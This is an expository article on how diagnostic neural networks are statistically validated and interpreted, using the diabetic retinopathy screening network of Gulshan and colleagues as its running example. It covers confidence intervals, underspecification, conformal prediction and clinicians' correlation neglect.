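# Interpretability and statistical validation of neural diagnostic systems

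## Diagnostic neural networks and how their accuracy is measured

A diagnostic neural network is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph, a heart tracing or a list of findings, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Developers collect cases that doctors have already diagnosed, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large mathematical function until its outputs match those diagnoses, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The resulting program can be highly accurate but opaque, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow why one picture yields "disease" and another does not. Statistical validation estimates how reliable such a program is by counting its right and wrong answers on patients with a known diagnosis. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow the reasons behind an output. Doctors have long wanted both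 evidence of reliability and understandable reasons from anyone who advises them, but with neural networks they often get only the counts of right and wrong answers.

### From labelled photographs to a yes or no

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is among the leading causes of vision loss. Screening services photograph the back of the eye, and a grader looks for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), bleeding and fatty deposits, then places the eye on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to the most advanced form. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network to grade these photographs.

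A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees labelled 128,175 retinal photographs, with each photograph graded three to seven times. The network's main task was to identify "referable" disease, meaning retinopathy of at least moderate severity, signs of swelling in the central retina, or both. At about that point, a patient needs closer follow-up than a yearly photograph.

The network is a function with 22 million adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the brightness of every pixel, combines neighbouring pixels into local features and those into larger ones, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. To adjust the weights, developers need a measure of error, called a loss function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the squared loss as a common choice. For a photograph x with true label y and network output f(x),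 this loss is (y − f(x))². If the label is 1, for disease, and the output is 0.3, the loss is 0.49. For each weight, the training procedure calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. The output for the same photograph might now be 0.35 and the loss 0.42. The procedure repeats this many times across the whole collection of photographs, without anyone defining a microaneurysm for the program.

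Gulshan and colleagues used 80% of their development photographs to set the weights. They kept the remaining 20%, the tuning set, for other decisions, such as when to stop training. They trained ten networks on the same data and averaged their outputs.

To turn an average output such as 0.4 into a decision, a screening clinic needs a threshold above which it refers the patient to a specialist. The team chose two thresholds using the development data. They set the higher one to match the rate at which the ophthalmologists cleared healthy eyes, about 98%, and the lower one to catch 97% of referable disease, because a screening tool should miss few cases.

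### Four counts and the measures they yield

The team then tested the finished network on photographs that had not been used to develop it. The larger test set, EyePACS-1, contained 8,788 photographs of adequate quality from an American retinal screening service. The results at the stricter threshold were as follows.

| | Referable disease present | Referable disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
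| Network flags the photograph | 617 | 150 | 767 |
| Network clears the photograph | 66 | 7,955 | 8,021 |
| Total | 683 | 8,105 | 8,788 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, here 617 of 683, or 90.3%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, 7,955 of 8,105, or 98.1%. Both run down the columns, so both start from the true diagnosis. A doctor holding a flagged photograph stands in the opposite position: she has the result and wants the diagnosis. Her figure runs along the top row. Of 767 flagged photographs 617 showed referable disease, which gives a positive predictive value of 80.4%. (The units here are photographs, roughly two to a patient, though the same arithmetic serves for people.)

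The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of diagnostic performance. The network classified 97.5% of these photographs correctly, but a program that labeled every one negative would have been correct on 92.2% without detecting any cases.

Positive predictive value has a trap of its own, because it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

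The prevalence of referable disease was 7.8% in EyePACS-1 and 14.6% in the second test set, Messidor-2. In Messidor-2, 220 of the network's 242 flags were correct, about 91%, although its sensitivity was somewhat lower than in EyePACS-1 and its specificity nearly the same. If the prevalence were 1% and the network kept its EyePACS-1 sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 273 of 10,000 photographs, 90 with referable disease and 183 without. About two-thirds of its flags would then be false alarms.

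Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At the lenient setting, sensitivity on EyePACS-1 rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%. Missed cases fell from 66 photographs to about 17, while false alarms rose from 150 to about 535. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless referral, which can't be determined from the network itself.

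To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the network's AUC on EyePACS-1 was 0.991.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration is how well the scores hold as probabilities. If a network is well calibrated, about one in five photographs that score about 0.2 show disease. A doctor who tells a patient "there is a 20% chance" is relying on calibration, whatever the AUC. Calibration particularly needed checking in the retinal network because its developers had deliberately oversampled abnormal photographs, so that 28.1% of those they assessed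 for referable disease had it. Scores that matched the frequencies in that sample would be too high in a clinic where the figure is 8%.

### Who decides what counts as disease

Filling in any cell of the table requires knowing the correct answer for each case. The test or judgement that supplies this answer is called the reference standard. For EyePACS-1 it was a vote of eight ophthalmologists, and a photograph counted as referable if at least half of them graded it so. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the photographs classed as referable, compared with 85.6% of the others. A network with a perfect score on this test would reproduce the majority opinion, and Gulshan and colleagues warned that it might do less well on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would overlook.

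Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how many cases a majority vote can miss. Three retina specialists graded a set of photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Individually, they had caught only 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse, and their majority vote had caught 88.1%. They identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. If a network had detected those cases, scoring it against the vote would have counted those detections as errors. When the team compared a separate panel of ophthalmologists with the same consensus, the disagreements often came from missed microaneurysms and from dust specks or lens artifacts that resembled disease. An improved network also showed a larger gain over the 2016 design when the team scored both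 against the consensus (AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.986) than when they scored both against majority votes.

### Internal and external tests

Photographs from the training set can't reliably measure a network's accuracy, because a function with 22 million weights can fit chance features of those particular cases. The tuning set is also unreliable, because the developers used it to choose their settings. A reliable measurement needs new cases, and their source matters. An internal test uses held-out patients from the development data, while an external test uses patients from elsewhere.

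EyePACS-1 is an internal test set, or nearly one, because its photographs came from the same screening service that supplied part of the development set, although the two sets did not overlap. Messidor-2 is an external test set, with photographs taken by three hospitals in France between 2005 and 2010 using a single model of camera. On Messidor-2 the AUC was 0.990, the specificity 98.5% and the sensitivity 87.0%. Chance could explain the drop in sensitivity, since the sample had only 254 diseased photographs. The network lost little accuracy in moving from American and Indian clinics to French ones. External tests are needed because accuracy can fall more than this when patients, equipment and habits differ from place to place, which statisticians call distribution shift.

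Measured accuracy also depends on which images the testers exclude. The EyePACS-1 table omits 1,158 photographs that the graders judged not fully readable, but a clinic cannot omit patients in this way. When Gulshan and colleagues included those photographs and treated an unreadable one as a reason for referral, specificity at the stricter threshold fell from 98.1% to 93.8%.

### Two ways of not knowing

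The team reported these results without knowing what in the photographs drove the scores, and wrote that "the exact features being used are still unknown". The network might have relied on the lesions that ophthalmologists look for, signs that they ignore, or quirks in how particular clinics took their pictures. The researchers hoped that including a wide range of cameras and clinics would make reliance on such quirks less likely.

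The procedure for training a neural network is well known, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, and students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves. But people cannot follow what the procedure does in a particular case, or how the trained network it produces works.

One gap concerns how training produced these weights rather than others. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*) call this "training opacity", and Stein and Raidl call it "learning opacity". The final weights are sensitive to their starting values, to small changes in the data and even to the order of the cases, and each adjustment changes the conditions for the next. Even engineers with complete access to the process cannot predict the final weights.

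The other gap appears when a clinician uses the trained network on a patient. Hatherley and colleagues call it inference opacity, meaning that experts who inspect the model cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. Someone with enough patience could take the 22 million weights, work through the multiplications on paper and arrive at the same score of 0.4, but would still not know why the model produced it. Inference opacity affects clinicians, while training opacity mainly troubles engineers who want to know which photographs led to a mistake or what a retrained version will do.

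### Models that people can follow, and explanations added later

One of two broad responses to inference opacity is to build an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for people to follow its computation. The usual example is a short decision tree, which might check whether the number of hemorrhages exceeds a threshold, then whether there are deposits near the centre of the retina, with each result determining the next check until the tree reaches a diagnosis. Much of the earlier work on automated retinal grading partly followed this approach, using programs that computed features experts had specified. The opaque approach had a clear advantage in the reported figures. On the French photographs, one earlier system had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 59.4%, while the 2016 network reached 96.1% and 93.9% at its lenient threshold, though differences in the reference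 standards make the comparison rough.

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the output most. A feature attribution gives each input, such as age or blood pressure, a number for how far it moved this patient's prediction above or below the average prediction. A written rationale states reasons for the diagnosis in prose.

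The explanation of the decision tree's output is the computation that produced it. A post hoc explanation, such as a heat map, is separate from the model and can misrepresent it, so experiments are needed to test whether it is faithful.

### An old demand

Doctors asked medical programs for reasons well before neural networks began to grade photographs. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) wrote about expert systems, which apply rules and methods written down by human designers. His test case was a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase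 sensitivity to the drug. The program could take the surgery into account, but its code did not record why surgery mattered.

Swartout compared a program that can describe its steps but not justify them to someone baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. A physician expects a human expert to be able to say whether he considered some factor, what difference a finding made, and how his advice follows from sound medical principles. Swartout held consulting programs to the same standard, and he thought that most physicians would reject one that only took in data and gave out answers. His remedy was to have another program build the consulting program from explicit medical knowledge and keep a record of each step, which could later be used to justify the advice.

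The remedy works for the digitalis program because its designers knew why surgery mattered and had merely left the reason out of the code. For a neural network, there may be no such reasoning to recover, because no designer went through it.

Baxt (1990), in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, trained a network to recognise heart attacks. He trained it on a randomly chosen half of the patients with heart attacks and half of those without, then tested it on the rest, which is the simplest form of internal test. The network correctly identified 92% of the patients with heart attacks and 96% of those without. After he removed the patients whose electrocardiogram already showed the diagnosis, it still found 80% of the heart attacks, which he judged substantially better than the published results for physicians or any other method. Interest grew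 quickly, and Dybowski, in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, counted more than 400 papers on neural networks in medicine for 1998 alone. Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002) tested a later version in *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*. It identified 121 of 128 heart attacks even though some of the data it required were missing.

In *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, Baxt (1994) also reported that the same clinical finding could affect the diagnosis quite differently depending on the patient's other findings, and that some of the associations behind the network's decisions departed from accepted clinical teaching. The network may have found something missing from the textbooks, or it may have fitted a peculiarity of the patients in the data. Its score on those patients would have been the same either way, and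 a physician of the kind Swartout described would want to know which it was before acting on the advice.

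## What a test on a sample of patients can establish

A civil engineer can work out how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. She knows the dimensions of the beams and the stiffness of the steel, and she can use the laws of mechanics to calculate the stress in each part and the load at which a beam would fail. Some of her figures come from tests on samples, such as pulling pieces of steel apart to measure its strength, but mechanics lets her apply them to a bridge that nobody has tested.

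The tester of an opaque diagnostic network has no such theory to connect its weights with disease, so she needs another way of diagnosing a new patient to find out whether the score for that patient's photograph is right. She can, however, count the network's right and wrong answers on patients with a known diagnosis and infer how often it is right for other patients. How reliable that inference is depends on how many patients she tested and how closely they resemble the rest.

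Formal verification is a partial exception. It proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a specified set. For a retinal network, the property might be that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% would never make the network clear a particular photograph it had flagged. The proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. If the network has wrongly cleared a photograph, a similar proof would establish only that it also clears all the slightly altered copies. Proving that the diagnoses are correct would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a diseased retina, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a network.

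### From a count to a range

Suppose a hospital tests a network on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease according to the reference standard. The network flags 90 of those 100, so its measured sensitivity is 90%. Another sample from the same hospital might have given 87% or 93%. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

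For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the true rate is p, the share observed in samples of n patients varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed share, written p̂, would fall within that distance. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

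(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a system detects the disease in 90 of 100 patients who have it, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. The lower end is about 83% because, if the true sensitivity were 82.6%, the standard deviation would be 3.8 percentage points, and the observed 90% would lie 1.96 standard deviations above the true value.

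Suppose that 5 of the 100 diseased patients have an unusual form of the disease, and that the network finds only 2 of them. It finds 88 of the other 95, so its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but its measured sensitivity for the unusual form is 40%. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 5 runs from about 12% to 77%, so the hospital can't tell whether the network misses nearly all such patients or finds three-quarters of them. If nobody recorded which patients had the unusual form, the hospital would see only the overall figure and would not know that the unusual form needed checking.

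A simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed share p̂ plus or minus 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of cases. For 2 out of 5 it gives an impossible range, from −3% to 83%. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared such methods by drawing thousands of simulated samples from the results of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks. With only ten cases per sample, the Wilson interval for accuracy typically contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Two popular methods based on resampling the data did so 91% and 88% of the time, and the Wald interval performed poorly. The differences mattered little above about 25 cases.

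No formula makes up for a small sample. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. André and colleagues found that classification studies typically needed about 250 cases for an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval five points wide took about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of correct answers across the classes, and more for the AUC.

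Only the diseased patients count towards the sample size for sensitivity. The retinal network of Gulshan and colleagues detected 617 of the 683 diseased photographs in its larger test, which gives a Wilson interval for sensitivity of about 88% to 92%. This interval is probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats every photograph as independent and a patient's two eyes tend to be alike.

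### Ruling out rare errors

A network that misses no diseased patients in a test may still miss some later. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it finds all n diseased patients in the test is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is 5%, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

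With 100 diseased patients and no misses, the network might therefore still miss 3 in 100. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 diseased patients with no misses. If 10% of its patients have the disease, it would have to test about 30,000 people, and if 1% have it, about 300,000. One miss among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

These numbers apply to each group separately. If the unusual form accounts for 5% of cases, finding 3,000 patients with that form would take about 60,000 patients with the disease, and at a prevalence of 10% the hospital would have to test about 600,000 people. Counting errors in a sample can show that a network is usually right with far fewer people than it takes to show that the network is almost never wrong about a rare kind of patient.

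### Missing intervals in published studies

According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI medical devices for approval. Researchers often leave them out. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Segmentation means outlining an organ or lesion in an image. More than half of the papers gave no measure of how much performance varied, and only one gave confidence intervals. The team then estimated the missing intervals for the 77 papers that supplied enough information. The median width was 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up.

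*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey to 126 papers from the same meeting on classification, a task closer to diagnosis. Over 80% claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% tested for statistical significance. Among the papers with a separate test set, the median size of that set was 500 images. If a network classifies 90% of 500 images correctly, the Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 92%, while the median improvement over the next-best method was one percentage point.

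For the 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, the team calculated the probability that the runner-up was in fact at least as good as the winner. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers and 30% in 58%. That does not mean 86% of the claims are false. But the probability cannot exceed 50% for a method that came out ahead, so above 30% the ranking is not much better than a coin toss. Researchers would need at least 4,000 images, eight times the usual 500, to support a gain of one point. The calculation depends on how often the two methods were right about the same images, which the papers did not report. The team estimated it from other datasets, and the conclusion held across a range of values.

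### When future patients differ

The intervals above assume that future patients will come from the same population and by the same route as the tested ones, and that clinics will photograph and diagnose them in the same way. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed.

A lower prevalence is one form of distribution shift, and, as the retinal example showed, it reduces the positive predictive value even if the network's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the hospital's network also has a specificity of 90%. Among the 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If a screening programme then uses it on 1,000 people of whom 1% have the disease, it flags 9 of the 10 with the disease and 99 of the 990 without it, and the predictive value falls to about 8%. Negative results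 become more reliable, because the share of cleared patients who have the disease falls from 10 in 820 to 1 in 892.

The programme can calculate all this in advance if it knows the local prevalence and if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change. People who go to hospital with symptoms often have more advanced disease than people who attend screening, and advanced disease is usually easier to see, so a sensitivity measured in the hospital could be too high for the screening programme.

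Distribution shift can also come from a new camera, a different mix of ages or a change in which patients doctors refer. Some networks have lost accuracy at new hospitals, and one that relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker on its X-rays, may fail where the marker is absent. A confidence interval does not account for this, because it covers only the random variation from sampling patients within the tested population. With 100,000 patients from one hospital, the interval would be very narrow, but it would apply only to that hospital.

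Testers can look for such problems with stress tests, a term used in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). They can calculate accuracy separately for each group of patients, test the system on images from a different instrument, or alter an image in a way that shouldn't affect the diagnosis and check whether the output changes. These tests replace part of the assumption with evidence, but only for the differences that testers thought to examine.

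### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a company trains ten networks on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the random starting values of some weights, and all ten do equally well on held-out patients. The choice among them could still matter, because equal scores don't show that the networks use the same features or would respond in the same way to a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but differently elsewhere.

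They demonstrated this with ten retinal networks similar to those of Gulshan and Krause. AUC varied more between networks on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with ten networks for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between networks within some skin types, and for one type the variation seemed larger than chance would produce (p = 0.03), but the team described those results as exploratory.

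The size of the effect was clearer with ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design to recognise everyday objects. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

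Underspecification differs from misleading training data. If a hospital's marker predicts disease in all the available data, training will tend to make every network rely on it. With underspecification, some networks may use the right features and others may not, and the standard test can't distinguish between them. A hospital that has tested one network thoroughly should therefore not assume that the results hold for a retrained version, even one with the same score.

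Later work found that such networks also disagree about individual patients from the familiar population. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the final layer. In the 20 groups used for the main experiments, the team could not statistically separate any network from the best in its group, with two exceptions. Yet the 50 networks in a group were not unanimous on 1.2% of images in one group trained on blood cells, the lowest share, and on 50% in one trained on breast ultrasound, the highest.

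Both findings need qualification. An image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest. The team also compared networks by checking whether their confidence intervals overlapped, which can miss real differences, especially in a test set as small as the 156 ultrasound images. When they used a stricter test that compares two networks on the same images, they found many more differences. In one group trained on abdominal scans, only 12% of the networks remained indistinguishable from the best. Still, in every group the test could not distinguish the best network from at least one other, and for some patients the choice between them would change the diagnosis.

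Random starting values also weaken claims that one method is better than another. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) added this variation to the calculation from *False Promises*. They assumed that retraining changes a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a typical value in earlier studies. Retraining alone then gives the difference between two models a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which a larger test set does not reduce. In their simulations, researchers needed a gap of more than three points to be confident that one method was better. The assumed variation came from datasets of only a few hundred images, so the problem may be smaller with larger datasets. It also matters less to a hospital that intends to use one fixed network, because the hospital can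 test that network directly.

### Which average applies to this patient?

Suppose every diseased patient who has had a certain operation has the unusual form of the disease, and no other patient does. A doctor whose patient has had the operation wants to know how likely the network is to detect the disease if it is present. The detection rate for all diseased patients in the sample is 90%, with an interval of 83% to 94%, but most of them had not had the operation. The rate for those who had is 40%, with an interval of 12% to 77%. If she also limits the comparison to patients of the same age and sex as hers, there may be none left in the sample.

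Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. Any person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and the data do not determine which rate is the person's own. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates the problem with the chance that a man named Sam will die within 12 months. A statistician can pick some of Sam's characteristics, find people who share them and calculate the proportion who died, but the answer depends on the characteristics chosen. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid models using different risk factors can therefore give the same patient very different risks.

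Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how large such disagreements can be in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied all of them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in statistical method, how the measurements were defined, which of three hospitals supplied the data, and which patients happened to be in the training sample. On average they separated malignant from benign tumours well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93.

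Even with 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the models' risk estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one patient they spanned 99. Doctors often use a risk of 10% as the threshold for specialist surgery, and on average 11% of the models gave estimates on the opposite side of it from the majority. More data reduced only the variation caused by chance differences between training samples. When those differences were the only source of variation, raising the number of training patients from 400 to 10,000 reduced the average span from 22 points to 4.

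These were regression and decision-tree models, and the larger training sets consisted of synthetic patients, so the figures may not carry over to neural networks that read images. The range would probably have been wider if the models had used different risk factors, which cause the disagreements Stern described, but they all used the same six predictors.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because different prediction methods can be calibrated on different groups and users can choose one whose probabilities match the observed frequencies in the groups that interest them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that data can at least show that a model is wrong. Nobody can measure one person's probability, but if a model predicts an average risk of 30% for a large group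 and 10% turn out to have the disease, the model has failed for that group. When two models disagree, a hospital could run the same check by following up the patients to whom one model gives a high risk and the other a low one.

Both replies apply to large groups, but the doctor's patient belongs to a group of five. Barreñada and colleagues accept that uncertainty about individuals will remain, but argue that a model can still be worth using if decisions based on it benefit patients overall and doctors take the uncertainty into account when they discuss treatment.

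### Calibration and abstention

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an easy case from a borderline one. If a network's threshold is 0.5, a patient with a score of 0.02 and another with 0.45 would both get "no disease". Reporting a calibrated probability preserves some of the difference, but that probability is still an average over everyone who received the same score.

Two perfectly calibrated models can disagree about the same person. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have a disease. One model gives all 100 a risk of 10%, which is calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Another gives 20 of them a risk of 40%, and 8 of those 20 have the disease. It gives the other 80 a risk of 2.5%, and 2 of those 80 have it. For each patient among the 20, the first model gives a risk of 10% and the second gives 40%, and both figures match the observed frequencies. The second model is more useful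 because it sorts patients into groups with different rates of disease, though a third model might divide the 20 further.

Another option is for the system to abstain in doubtful cases and pass them to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five or ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when all their members agreed. Some patients got no diagnosis, but the diagnoses given were more often correct, and in most of the datasets a different group of networks was more likely to give the same answer. Barreñada and colleagues mention the possibility of withholding any prediction that rests on the equivalent of fewer than ten patients.

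To judge a system that can abstain, a hospital needs to know how many patients get an answer and how often those answers are right. Suppose the network in the running example abstains on 200 of the 1,000 patients, and that these include 70 of its 100 errors. Its error rate is 3.8% on the remaining 800, compared with 10% on all 1,000, but doctors now have to examine the other 200 cases. Abstention fails when a system gives a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. On chest X-rays, Lockfisch's networks sometimes all gave the same wrong diagnosis, and adding more networks with the same fault would not have exposed it.

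### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often such lists will contain the right one. Suppose a skin clinic wants its lists to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It sets aside 99 patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training, and notes the probability that the network gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.15, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient with probabilities of 0.60 for a harmless mole, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.10 for keratosis, a benign growth, the list would contain mole and melanoma.

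The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 patients by the probability that the network gives to each patient's true diagnosis. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, she is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. She therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the probability for her true diagnosis reaches the cutoff and the diagnosis is on her list. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor network tends to produce long lists. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the 100 patients arrived carries no information. Distribution shift can break this assumption, just as it can make a confidence interval misleading.

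The 90% is also an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) gives the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of cases and hard in the rest. Lists that include the true diagnosis in every easy case but no hard one meet the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a hypothetical skin clinic with 95% white patients and 5% black patients. Its lists could include the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients and still reach 90% overall. The same paper reports this kind of imbalance on a public collection of skin images. Although the overall guarantee held, the lists included the true diagnosis more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for every other type of lesion, including melanoma.

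*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the guarantee is also an average over the sets of patients that a clinic might have set aside. A clinic uses only one such set, so the share of its future lists that contain the right diagnosis may fall below that average. With 99 patients, this share has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across sets.

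A doctor would like conditional coverage, which means a 90% chance that the list includes the correct diagnosis for patients with exactly her patient's characteristics. Standard conformal prediction does not provide this, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes ways to measure how far a given method falls short. A clinic can come closer by calculating a separate cutoff for each group that matters, but a 90% guarantee then requires at least nine diagnosed patients in each group. With only the five patients who had the unusual form, the method could meet the guarantee only by listing every possible diagnosis.

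## What is lost when the factors behind a diagnosis are unknown

A hospital may know that a network detects 90% of diseased patients but not which image features drive its output. Doctors then find it harder to combine the output with their own findings, to settle a disagreement with it, and to notice when it doesn't suit a particular patient. They also lose a clue about what to treat and have less to tell the patient. Engineers lose a way to trace an error to its source, and researchers lose a chance to learn about the disease.

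Maya Krishnan, as summarised by Hatherley and colleagues, distinguishes three problems that overlap with these losses. The justification problem is that clinicians are not justified in accepting an output if they cannot understand the reasoning behind it. The antidiscrimination problem is that, without that understanding, they cannot detect whether bias or a spurious association has distorted the output. The reconciliation problem is that they also cannot rationally resolve a disagreement between the output and their own judgement. Hatherley and colleagues argue that hospitals can address such problems without making the model understandable, for instance by telling doctors how reliable it is. Reliability information helps much more with some of the losses than with others.

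### Counting the same sign twice

In the running example, the hospital's network has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the share of diseased patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do, here 90% / 10% = 9. To update a probability, a doctor converts it to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a positive result makes the odds 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

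Now suppose the doctor has also seen a shadow on the patient's X-ray, and that this sign has a likelihood ratio of 9 as well. If the shadow and the network's result are independent among diseased patients and among healthy ones, she can multiply by both ratios:

1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%

But if the network responds only to the same shadow, its result adds no information, and the probability stays at 50%. Intermediate cases are also possible. Of the 1,000 patients, 90 with the disease and 90 without it have the shadow, and the probability depends on how many in each group the network flags.

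| Relation between shadow and flag | Diseased patients with both | Healthy patients with both | Probability of disease given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Partly overlapping | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| Identical | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In every row the network flags 90 diseased and 90 healthy patients in total, so its sensitivity and specificity don't change from row to row. In the overlapping case, for example, it also flags 5 of the 10 diseased patients without the shadow and 45 of the 810 healthy ones. The doctor therefore can't tell from the usual test results whether to believe 50% or 90%, and she might order surgery at one figure and another scan at the other.

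The gap can be wider for a rare disease. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, which a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the time with a false alarm rate of 1%. If either one judges a patient positive, the probability that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%, but two independent positives raise it to 83.1%.

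A doctor who treats overlapping evidence as independent makes an error called correlation neglect. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists did this with AI predictions. Amin and colleagues derive its effect on decisions:

benefit of AI assistance = value of the new information − cost of combining it badly

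The first term is the improvement that a perfect reasoner would get from adding the AI's output to what the doctor already knows. The second term can be larger than the first, so an informative output can make the doctor's decisions worse. In the mathematical model, whether assistance helps depends on how much of the AI's evidence the doctor already has. When that share is low, assistance helps. When it is intermediate, a strong AI system helps but a weak one does harm. When it is high, either the doctor alone or the AI alone does better than the doctor with assistance.

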